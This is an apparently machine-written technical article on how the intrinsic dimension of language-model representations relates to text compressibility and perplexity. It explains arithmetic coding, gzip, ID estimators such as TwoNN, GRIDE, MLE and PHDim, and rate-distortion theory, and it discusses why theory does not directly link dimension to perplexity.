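# Intrinsic dimension, text compressibility and perplexity in language models

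## What do intrinsic dimension, compressibility and perplexity each measure?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. Compressibility is how much a text shrinks when compressed without losing information, and it measures nearly the same thing as perplexity if the compression program uses the model's own predictions. Intrinsic dimension is a geometric quantity, the number of independent directions in which the model's internal vectors vary.

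A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text. The model processes the text through a series of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer uses the lists of numbers from the layer below to compute a new list for every token, called the token's representation, or hidden state, at that layer. In the models at issue here, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the model turns the representation in the top layer into probabilities for the next token. OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per representation, so each token's representation at each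 layer is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

### From prediction to code length

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one object among about a million, as in the children's game Twenty Questions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to let a small model learn from a larger one. A predictable answer carries less information on average. When "yes" has a probability of 0.8, a good code uses about 0.72 bits per answer on average.

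Surprisal applies this to tokens. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/16 costs four, 1/1,024 costs ten, and a token the model was certain of costs nothing. Adding up the surprisals of all *n* tokens gives the code length of the text under the model:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

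This sum is also almost exactly the size, in bits, of the file produced by compressing the text with the model's probabilities and arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method step by step. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that occurs, divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that occurred, and specifying a number inside an interval of width *w* takes about −log₂ *w* bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the width is 1/16 and the number takes about four bits, the sum of the three surprisals (1, 2 and 1). Ignoring rounding, the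 overhead is at most two bits for the whole text. Anyone with the same model can decode the number by repeating the divisions and checking at each step which share contains it.

Dividing the code length by the number of tokens gives the average surprisal, or cross-entropy, which is the quantity that next-token training minimises. Perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L(x)/n}$$

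Suppose a model has a perplexity of 16 on some text. Since 16 is 2⁴, encoding the text using the model's predictions takes an average of 4 bits per token, so 1,000 tokens take 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Perplexity doesn't show how uncertainty varies from token to token, though. It is also 16 if the model gives every second token a probability of 1 and each of the others a probability of 1/256.

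Many publications report the logarithm of perplexity and use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, takes the negative natural log of the probability it assigns to "chocolate", does the same for every other token, and averages the results. On this scale, a perplexity of 16 becomes 2.77. One bit per token is 0.69. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared yardstick for AI developers and predicts further transformative capabilities once models enter a window around this value, from about 0.68 to 0.7.

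Perplexity is hard to compare across models because it is measured per token, and models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity for reasons unrelated to better prediction. If one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens at 4 bits each and another splits it into 2,000 tokens at 2 bits each, both need 500 bytes, but their perplexities are 16 and 4. The usual remedy is to divide the code length by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, did this for 31 models. They also gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because a longer context makes the next token easier to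 predict. Average benchmark scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of general knowledge, coding and mathematics.

Perplexity therefore depends on both the model and the text. A researcher can fix the model and compare how well it predicts different texts, or fix the text and compare how well different models predict it. These are different experiments, and their results need not agree. Perplexity in this sense describes a model after pretraining, the stage of plain next-token prediction. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on the reinforcement learning that later turns the model into an assistant.

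### gzip size and Kolmogorov complexity

Some studies of dimension measure compressibility with gzip, a general-purpose compression program, rather than a language model. Gzip replaces each repeated string of characters with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence and gives the most common symbols the shortest codes. It uses no prior information about English, so it has to store the last word of a proverb in full unless that word has appeared earlier in the same file, whereas a language model can predict the word if it met the proverb in training.

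The gap between the two is large. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed three texts with gzip and with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and measured the results in bits per byte, where uncompressed text is 8.

| Text | gzip | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news from 2026 | 3.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Papal encyclical, May 2026 | 2.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 2.11 | 1.87 |

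gzip and the models put the three texts in the same order, but the distances differ. Joyce's novel costs gzip about a fifth more per byte than the news does, while it costs the larger Qwen model three times as much. Presumably the invented words defeat what the model has learned about English, whereas gzip had no such knowledge to lose. Greene picked the news and the encyclical because they appeared after the models' release. A text that was in the training data can have a low perplexity simply because the model has memorised it.

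These figures leave out the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the file. The smallest Qwen model takes up 600 megabytes. Including it brings the one-megabyte news sample to about 4,800 bits per byte, and Greene estimates that the model compresses better than zstd, a more modern relative of gzip, only on collections larger than roughly 2.9 gigabytes. Studies of intrinsic dimension ignore the model's size, which is reasonable when one model processes every text, because it is then the same for all of them.

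How well gzip compresses text also depends on the size of the file. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size when gzip processed it continuously, but only to 48.1% when they cut it into pieces of 2,048 bytes, because short pieces contain fewer repeats. Gzip results for one paragraph are therefore hardly comparable with those for ten thousand paragraphs in a single file.

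Both kinds of code length stand in for a more fundamental quantity, the text's Kolmogorov complexity, which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) introduces as the length of the shortest computer program that prints the text and then halts. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of π also have a very low complexity, but gzip can shorten them only by exploiting the fact that they use just ten different characters. No compressor can close the gap between compressed length and Kolmogorov complexity for every text because, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, no program can take an arbitrary string and output its Kolmogorov complexity. A compressor does give an upper bound, since the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the text.

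In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) use gzip size to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and they warn that gzip size reflects only the surface forms of words. Low perplexity and a small gzip file are therefore different findings about a text, even though papers may call both "compression".

### Intrinsic, linear and ambient dimension

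Dots along a semicircle on a sheet of paper have an ambient dimension of 2, because the paper has two coordinates. Their intrinsic dimension (ID) is 1, because a single number, the distance along the curve from one end, is enough to locate any dot. Their linear dimension is 2, because no straight line passes through all of them, so describing them with straight axes takes two. Placing the same flat sheet in a room raises the ambient dimension to 3, and placing it in a space with 4,096 coordinates raises it to 4,096, but the intrinsic and linear dimensions stay the same.

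Researchers usually measure linear dimension with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The linear dimension is the number of directions needed to cover a chosen share of the total variance, which Lee and colleagues set at 99%. At this threshold, PCA may count a slightly bent arc as one-dimensional, because more than 99% of the arc's variance can lie along one direction.

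A curve that winds through many directions has a high linear dimension, but its ID is still 1. Language models seem to produce representations with a similar gap. Lee and colleagues found that the same sets of representations had IDs on the order of ten and linear dimensions on the order of a thousand.

Most ID estimators limit the effect of curvature by using the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. This works because a small enough piece of a curved shape is nearly flat, like a small patch of the Earth's surface. Every published ID is an estimate because it is calculated from the points alone, without access to the underlying shape.

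### Which points, and which intrinsic dimension

An ID describes a set of points, and researchers can choose different sets from the same model. For corpus-level ID, they run thousands of texts through the model and keep one point per text, the representation of its last token. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023), an early study of whole corpora, uses the last token because only its representation can draw on the entire text. Each collection in that study had at least 10,000 texts. For prompt-level ID, researchers keep the representations of all the tokens in a single text, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 points. In both cases, each layer has its own set of points and therefore its own ID.

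Corpus-level ID describes how texts differ from one another and gives one number for the whole collection. Prompt-level ID describes how the tokens within one text differ, so researchers can compare it with that text's perplexity. If ten thousand weather reports were identical except for the temperature and wind speed, their last-token points might well lie on a two-dimensional surface. The tokens within each report would still be a varied set of words, and their points need not be confined to so few dimensions. A finding about one kind of ID is therefore weak evidence about the other.

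There is also an unrelated quantity with the same name. In research on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, "intrinsic dimension" means the smallest number of adjustable parameters with which the model can still learn the task to a set standard. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, write the adapted parameters as

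$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

where θ₀ is the original model, θ_d is a list of only *d* trainable numbers, and *P* spreads those numbers over the full set of parameters. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* that reaches the standard. They trained Google's Gemma-3 4B on school mathematics problems with short written explanations, and about 3.9 million trainable numbers sufficed. With two irrelevant steps inserted into each explanation, the figure rose to 533 million. A parameter ID in the millions and a representation ID of about ten do not contradict each other, because one measures how much of a model has to change for a task and the other measures the shape of a cloud of points in a model that stays as it is. From here on, ID means the ID of representations.

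Studies that compare ID with perplexity mostly report a Spearman correlation (ρ), which measures how well the ranking of items by ID agrees with their ranking by perplexity. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Because ρ depends only on order, replacing perplexity with its logarithm doesn't change it.

The definitions of intrinsic dimension and perplexity do not link the two. Intrinsic dimension is computed from distances between vectors inside the model, and perplexity from the probabilities at its output. Cheng and colleagues knew of no proof that the two forms of compression are equivalent. Good prediction could go with low dimension, high dimension or neither. A predictable text leaves little open, so a few directions might be enough to represent it. But a model may predict a text well because it tracks many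 separate features of the context, and each could need its own direction.

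## How is intrinsic dimension estimated from a model's representations?

Researchers first turn a collection of texts into one set of points per layer. They then apply an estimator, a statistical procedure that usually uses only the distances between those points. Choices at both stages affect the result.

### From texts to points

In their 2023 study of whole corpora, Cheng and colleagues drew at most 50,000 texts from each collection and split texts that were too long for the model. They ran the texts through models from the OPT family and saved the last-token representations in one table per layer, with a row for each text. The estimator calculates one intrinsic dimension from each table, so a model with 32 layers has 32 estimates.

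The choice of texts determines what the ID describes. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo et al., 2024) sampled 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three corpora and split each sample into five sets of 10,000. Keeping the passages the same length prevents text length from affecting comparisons between corpora, and the five sets show how much the estimate varies by chance. The resulting ID describes only short contexts, although passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results for the two models tested. Because passages could stop mid-sentence, the last token could be almost any word, and the variety of last words can affect the estimate.

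Keeping only the last token's representation suits questions about what the model will predict next, but it discards those of all earlier tokens. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) instead uses the top-layer representations of every token in a text. It excludes texts of under 150 tokens because the estimates for short texts varied too much. Even in a long text, adjacent tokens share almost all of their context, so their representations violate the usual formulas' assumption that the points are independent.

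Many studies then reduce the estimates for all layers to one number. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used the maximum as a cautious upper bound, and noted that the choice matters less because ID was fairly flat across layers for most datasets. But Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found a clear peak in the same model, OPT-6.7b, at roughly layers 17 to 23. The two studies used different texts and different estimators, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. If there is a peak, the maximum reflects only a few layers while the mean includes them all, so the choice between them can change which of two models has the higher ID. The maximum also tends to be too high, because it favours layers whose ID is overestimated.

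### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours". The method needs only two distances for each point, the distance *r*₁ to the nearest other point and the distance *r*₂ to the second nearest. Their ratio, μ = *r*₂/*r*₁, is never below 1, and it tends to be closer to 1 the more dimensions the points fill.

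To see why, suppose that the points around a given point lie scattered at random with uniform density. Draw a ball around it that just reaches the second neighbour. Only the first neighbour lies inside, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio exceeds some value μ exactly when the first neighbour lies within a smaller ball of radius *r*₂/μ. In *d* dimensions volume grows as the *d*-th power of the radius, so the chance of this is

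$$P(\text{ratio} > \mu) = \frac{(r_2/\mu)^d}{r_2^d} = \mu^{-d}$$

and the chance of a ratio no larger than μ is

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

The formula doesn't contain the density of points, so one calculation can cover both crowded and sparse regions. Density only has to be roughly constant from each point out to its second neighbour. If the intrinsic dimension is *d*, half of all ratios of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance should exceed 2^(1/*d*), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

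The maximum-likelihood estimate is the *d* that makes the observed ratios most probable. Differentiating *F* gives the probability density *d*μ^(−*d*−1), so the log-likelihood of *N* ratios is

$$N \ln d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i$$

This is highest where its derivative with respect to *d*, *N*/*d* − Σ ln μᵢ, equals zero. Hence

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

Here is the calculation for five points.

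| Ratio μ | ln μ | 1/ln μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.049 | 20.5 |
| 1.10 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 1.02 | 0.020 | 50.5 |
| 1.20 | 0.182 | 5.5 |
| 1.08 | 0.077 | 13.0 |

The logarithms add up to 0.423, and 5/0.423 is about 11.8. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, and removing the ratio of 1.20 would raise it to 16.6. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, show that the formula overestimates the dimension on average and that replacing *N* with *N* − 1 in the numerator corrects this, which lowers the five-point estimate to 9.5. Their 95% confidence interval for these five ratios is about 3.8 to 24.2. The standard error, as a share of the true dimension, is 1/√(*N* − 2), or 58% for five points, 8% for 150 and 1% for 10,000. These figures cover only sampling error and assume that the estimator's assumptions hold.

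The original method estimates *d* by fitting a line. Since −ln(1 − *F*(μ)) = *d* ln μ, plotting the left side against ln μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme values can tilt the line. On a 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, leaving them out changed the estimate from about 6 to about 22. On a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which has dimension 2, the estimate was 2.01 with or without them.

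The assumption of uniform density is harder to meet in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many points. Even the nearest neighbours are therefore far apart in any realistic sample, and the density can change considerably between them. Denti and colleagues advise treating estimates from such sparse, high-dimensional data as lower bounds.

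### GRIDE and the choice of scale

Noise, by contrast, pushes estimates up. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and then added random noise to all three coordinates. The spiral has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number fixes each point's position along it, but TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99. The noise scatters points in all three directions, and a point's two nearest neighbours are so close that noise largely determines where they lie.

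The remedy is to use larger neighbourhoods. One way is to thin out the data, which moves every point's neighbours further away. Facco and colleagues did this with 50,000 points on a plane, with slight noise added in 20 other directions. Subsamples of around 1,000 points gave a stable estimate of 2, while larger subsamples gave higher estimates because their neighbourhoods were small enough for the noise to matter.

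GRIDE, the Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator that Denti and colleagues introduced, achieves this without discarding points, by measuring distances to more remote neighbours. Studies of language models usually take the distance to the 2*k*-th neighbour and divide it by the distance to the *k*-th, where *k* is the neighbourhood scale. If density is uniform out to the 2*k*-th neighbour, this ratio has the probability density

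$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(k,k)}\;\mu^{-kd-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{k-1}$$

where *B*(*k*, *k*), the beta function, is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Setting *k* = 1 recovers the TwoNN density, *d*μ^(−*d*−1).

The idea behind the formula is that a ball reaching the 64th neighbour has about twice the volume of a ball reaching the 32nd, so its radius is about 2^(1/*d*) times as large. The median ratio is 2^(1/*d*) at every *k*, but the ratios cluster more tightly around it as *k* grows. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the curves for 1, 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, which overlap less as *k* grows from 1 to 256, making the dimensions easier to tell apart. For *k* above 1, the best *d* has no closed formula, so a computer searches for it numerically.

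The drawback of a larger *k* is that the density has to be uniform over a wider area. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between robustness to noise and local uniformity. The estimate may reflect noise when *k* is very small, and curvature and changes in density when *k* is very large. Analysts therefore repeat the estimate for *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and look for a plateau, a range of *k* over which it hardly changes.

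Cheng, Doimo and colleagues picked the plateau by eye and used one *k* for all layers of a given model on a given corpus. They usually chose a *k* near 32, but their choices ranged from 8 to 256 across the normal and shuffled corpora. Halving or doubling *k* barely changed the results. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports scanning *k* for every model, training checkpoint and layer, and gives an example in which *k* runs from 1 to 4,096.

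When the dimension is high, a plateau is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large change in the number of neighbours, *k*, corresponds to a small change in distance. In ten dimensions with uniform density, a ball containing four times as many neighbours has a radius only 4^(1/10), or about 1.15, times as large. An estimate that stays the same from *k* = 16 to *k* = 64 is therefore stable over only a 15% increase in distance. Even increasing *k* from 1 to 4,096 increases the distance by a factor of only about 2.3.

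### MLE, ESS, PHDim and PCA

MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation, although GRIDE maximises a likelihood too. It uses the distances to all of a point's *k* nearest neighbours. The estimate for a single point *x* is

$$\hat{d}(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln (r_k / r_j)}$$

With *k* = 2 this becomes 1/ln μ, the right-hand column of the table above. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that GRIDE at its smallest scale reduces to the same estimator. The result still depends on how one combines the estimates from different points. The plain average of the five values in that column is 20.0, whereas TwoNN averages the logarithms before inverting and gets 11.8 from the same distances. A larger *k* narrows the gap because it makes each point's estimate vary less.

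Expected simplex skewness (ESS) estimates dimension from angles. It takes a small group of neighbours, ten in the study by Cheng and colleagues, and draws lines from the centre of the group to its members. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles. One way to measure this is to divide the area of the triangle formed by two of the lines by the area it would have if they met at a right angle. For random directions, this ratio averages 64% on a plane, 79% in three dimensions and 95% in ten. ESS makes this kind of comparison and reports the dimension that fits best, assuming the neighbours are spread evenly over a nearly flat patch.

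PHDim, the persistent homology dimension, can be calculated from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. For *n* random points in *d* dimensions, the total length of the tree grows in proportion to

$$n^{(d-1)/d}$$

Doubling the number of points leaves the tree's length about the same if the points lie on a line, multiplies it by 1.41 on a surface, and multiplies it by 1.87 in ten dimensions. To estimate the dimension *d*, one measures the tree's length for random subsamples of several sizes and finds the slope *s* of log length against log *n*, where *n* is the number of points. The dimension is 1/(1 − *s*). A slope of 0.90 gives 10 and a slope of 0.92 gives 12.5, so a small error in the slope can noticeably change the estimate. Pedashenko and colleagues caution that random subsampling makes results vary somewhat from run to run.

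PHDim does not require the points to be randomly scattered. *IdEst* (2026) demonstrates this with points spaced evenly along a helix, a curve with an ID of 1. As the number of points grows, PHDim's spanning-tree estimate approaches 1, while MLE's stays wrong and TwoNN's tends to infinity. TwoNN fails because it divides by ln μ, which is almost zero when a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

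The linear dimension that PCA gives depends on a cut-off. Instead of the 99% threshold that Lee and colleagues used, Cheng and colleagues counted every direction with more than a twentieth of the variance of the largest. The participation ratio avoids a cut-off. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the PCA directions, it is

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

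Ten equal variances with all the rest zero give a value of 10.

Linear measures can also come out too low in small samples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for the participation ratio one would measure with *P* texts and *Q* coordinates:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

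If the true value is 100, the estimate from 100 texts and 4,096 coordinates is about 49. They also tested last-token representations from Meta's Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary formula gave far lower values than their corrected one, although the curve across layers kept roughly the same shape.

### How far the estimators agree

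Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations, so researchers mostly check estimators against one another. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tried twelve estimators on language data. Nine use nearest neighbours, including TwoNN, MLE and ESS. The other three are PCA, Correlation Dimension and Fisher Separability. Correlation Dimension measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius. Fisher Separability measures how many points a hyperplane can separate from the rest, and compares the result with that for points spread evenly over a sphere.

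Three of the nine neighbour-based methods gave no sensible values. One returned 10 for almost every layer of every dataset, and the other two returned numbers close to the ambient dimension. Cheng and colleagues had trouble finding settings that worked, so the methods may not be at fault. The other six ranked the datasets by ID in a fairly similar order. ESS was the only estimator whose results correlated significantly with those of all the others, so Cheng and colleagues used it for their main results.

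PCA and Fisher Separability were the worst at predicting perplexity. PCA assumes the underlying shape is flat, and Fisher Separability is known to give low values when points are unevenly spread, as language models' representations are. Even estimators that rank datasets similarly can differ in how their estimates change across layers. For a collection of tweets in OPT-6.7b, plotting estimated dimension by layer gave differently shaped curves for different methods.

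In the same study, Cheng and colleagues tested how many texts an estimate needs. They drew random samples of about 200 to 50,000 texts from a large collection of text from books and estimated the dimension of their representations in the last layer of OPT-6.7b. Most estimates rose with sample size and settled at around 10,000 texts, while PCA and Fisher Separability settled earlier. A collection of 1,000 texts could therefore seem lower-dimensional than one of 20,000 because it is smaller. The test covers only one corpus and one layer, and Cheng and colleagues treat 10,000 as a rule of thumb. The test also can't rule out a slow further rise, since in ten dimensions five times as many points shorten the distances between neighbours by only about 15%.

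Pedashenko and colleagues later compared four estimators on single texts, using all the tokens in each. They applied PHDim, TwoNN, MLE and TLE, which is related to MLE but designed for very small neighbourhoods, to representations from Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa. Every pair of estimators had a correlation above 0.45. PHDim correlated most strongly with the others, above 0.67 when both estimators used the same model's representations, and TwoNN correlated least.

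A correlation of 0.45 means that a straight-line prediction from one estimate accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the other, so two estimators can easily disagree about which of two texts has the higher ID. The way the team selected texts may have favoured PHDim. They removed short texts and any text for which PHDim was unstable or fell outside the range 2 to 18 in any of the three models. Together, these two rules removed about a third of the collection.

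Agreement between estimators does not show that they are accurate. TwoNN, MLE and TLE all assume roughly uniform density near each point, so they can all be wrong at once. Schulte (2026) argues in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that common estimators do not track the true ID at all.

Cheng and colleagues recommend neighbour-based estimators for language data because these reliably predict perplexity and how easily a model adapts to a dataset. That criterion is sensible for choosing a useful predictor, but it risks circularity when the question is whether ID and perplexity are related. A researcher who rejects estimators as poor measures of dimension because they don't track perplexity will find a relationship even if the true dimension is unrelated to perplexity.

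Their main result is less exposed to this problem, because they chose ESS for its agreement with other estimators and reported the alternatives in an appendix. Even so, nine working estimators and eight ways of summarising the layers make 72 possible correlations with perplexity for each model. At the appendix's significance threshold of 0.1, about seven of them would pass by chance on average if no relationship existed. Choosing the estimator, scale and layer summary before looking at perplexity would avoid this. So would choosing estimators by their accuracy on data of known dimension, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no such benchmark for language.

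## Is there a theoretical reason for dimension and code length to be related?

When the thing to be stored is a continuous quantity, dimension does govern code length. Recording a number between 0 and 1 to within an eighth takes 3 bits. A point in a ten-dimensional cube needs ten such numbers, or 30 bits. In general, locating a point in a *d*-dimensional set to precision ε takes about

$$d \cdot \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

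bits, so each halving of ε costs one more bit per dimension. The ambient dimension hardly matters. Points on a smooth ten-dimensional surface in a space with 4,096 coordinates also cost ten extra bits per halving, because ten numbers locate a point on a known surface. The surface's size and shape only add a fixed amount to the total.

### Information dimension and rate-distortion dimension

Rényi (1959), in *On the dimension and entropy of probability distributions*, made this growth in bits the definition of dimension. Round every coordinate of a random point *X* down to a multiple of 1/*m*, and let *H* be the entropy of the rounded point, which is the average number of bits an ideal code needs for it. The information dimension is

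$$d(X) = \lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{H([X]_m)}{\log_2 m}$$

In *Stochastics*, a history of Hungarian information theory, Csiszár sets out the main cases, all assuming that the point rounded to whole numbers has finite entropy. A random vector with a probability density in *d*-dimensional space has information dimension *d*. A discrete variable has dimension 0, because finer rounding eventually adds no information. Mixtures of the two fall in between. For example, a number that is 0 half the time and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1 has dimension ½, because only half the draws take more bits to record as the rounding gets finer. For curved surfaces, *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (Geiger and Koch, 2017) cites Rényi's claim that a distribution spread over a smooth *n*-dimensional surface has information dimension *n*, however many coordinates the surrounding space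 has, and ID estimators try to recover this *n*.

Rounding each coordinate separately is rarely the most economical way to store a vector. Rate-distortion theory looks for the smallest number of bits, *R*(*D*), that any method needs if the mean squared error may not exceed *D*. Kawabata and Dembo (1994), in *The rate-distortion dimension of sets and measures*, studied how fast *R*(*D*) grows as the permitted error shrinks, and proved that the rate is Rényi's information dimension:

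$$2 \lim_{D \to 0} \frac{R(D)}{\log_2 (1/D)} = d(X)$$

The 2 is there because *D* is a squared error. If ten independent, normally distributed coordinates have variance 1 and each is allowed a mean squared error of 1/64, a typical error is 1/8. The theoretical minimum is then ½ log₂ 64 = 3 bits per coordinate, or 30 bits in total, the same as for the cube.

The equality also extends to sequences of dependent values. Rezagah, Jalali and colleagues (2016) showed this for stationary processes under certain conditions in *Rate-Distortion Dimension of Stochastic Processes*, and Geiger and Koch removed the conditions by redefining the information dimension of a process. The link between dimension and bits is therefore firmly established for lossy compression of continuous data.

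### Why the theorem does not reach perplexity

*Double variational principle for mean dimension* (2019) explains that entropy is the limit for storing discrete variables exactly. A continuous variable has infinite entropy, so it can only be stored approximately, and rate-distortion theory handles that case. Text is discrete and perplexity measures lossless compression, so the decoder must recover each token exactly, with no error tolerance ε.

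The two code lengths also measure different things. In rate-distortion theory, the code length is the number of bits needed to store a model's state. Perplexity reflects the number of bits needed to store the next token when the decoder has already computed that state from the earlier tokens. Suppose a long and original argument ends by quoting a proverb. The state before the proverb's last word may take many bits to describe, because it reflects everything that came before, even though the last word itself may take almost none.

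Rényi's own formula separates the two quantities. For fine rounding, the entropy of the rounded point is approximately

$$H([X]_m) \approx d \log_2 m + H_d$$

where *H_d* is a constant. When *X* is discrete, *d* is 0 and the constant is the ordinary Shannon entropy. With one point per text and only finitely many texts of a given maximum length, the points in a layer form a discrete set with an information dimension of exactly 0. The information content of the texts is all in the constant, which the definition of dimension discards. An estimated ID of ten can therefore only describe how the cloud of points looks over some range of distances.

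One inequality does hold over such a range. The last token's representation is a function of the text, so describing it to any precision takes no more bits, on average, than describing the text. If a cloud looks ten-dimensional while the distance scale halves *s* times, the texts' average code length must be at least about 10*s* bits. Passages of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 16 average 80 bits, so their cloud can look ten-dimensional over at most eight halvings. But estimators work over a much narrower range, only about 1.2 halvings in ten dimensions even when *k* runs from 1 to 4,096. The inequality then requires only about 12 bits per text, which nearly any corpus satisfies, whether its perplexity is high or low.

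Cheng and colleagues knew of no analytical equivalence between dimension and code length, so they tested the relationship by experiment. Explaining their result theoretically requires looking at how a model turns its states into predictions.

### From logits to entropy

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, propose such a reason for prompt-level ID. Their argument starts at the top layer. There the model has one fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. Multiplying the state *h* by each of these vectors gives one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

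$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The map from states to logits is linear, so it should leave the dimension nearly unchanged. Geiger and Koch prove that a map preserves information dimension if it stretches and shrinks distances only by bounded factors, which a linear map does if it sends no two states to the same logits. Estimates could still shift, because the map may change which points are neighbours, but in practice they barely do. Using 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, Viswanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the logarithms of the states' ID and the logits' ID in Llama 3 8B.

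The difficult part is going from the dimension of the logits to the entropy of the predictions. Viswanathan and colleagues work out a toy case in which the model chooses among *D* tokens and every possible set of probabilities for them is equally likely. With two tokens, the probability *p* of one of them is uniform between 0 and 1. The average of −*p* ln *p* is then 1/4, and the two tokens together give an expected entropy of 1/2 in natural units, or 0.72 bits. For *D* tokens, the expected entropy is

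$$\langle S \rangle = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{D} \approx \ln D - 0.42$$

Ten tokens give 2.78 bits, twenty give 3.75 and a hundred give 6.04, so doubling *D* adds about one bit. Viswanathan and colleagues treat *D* as the dimension, although the probabilities of *D* tokens have only *D* − 1 degrees of freedom because they must add up to 1. This makes little difference when *D* is large.

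The last step is from entropy to surprisal. The entropy of a prediction equals its expected surprisal if the model's probabilities are right. Viswanathan and colleagues expect average entropy and average surprisal to agree over a long prompt, and in Llama they nearly did. But the probabilities must also match how often tokens occur. Suppose a model always gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.99, but that token occurs only half the time. Its average entropy is 0.08 bits and its average surprisal is 3.3 bits, however long the text.

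The toy case relies on two assumptions. The first is that each added dimension adds another candidate token, so dimension and the number of candidate tokens are practically the same. In a real model they can be very different. If the predictions move along a single curve close to equal probabilities for 50,000 tokens, their dimension is 1 but their entropy is nearly 15.6 bits. The second assumption is that the predictions evenly fill the whole space of possible probabilities. If they instead form a small ten-dimensional cloud over eleven tokens, their entropy is near 3.5 bits when the cloud lies around equal probabilities and near zero when it lies where one token is almost certain. Viswanathan and colleagues say that a general proof for realistic logits remains open.

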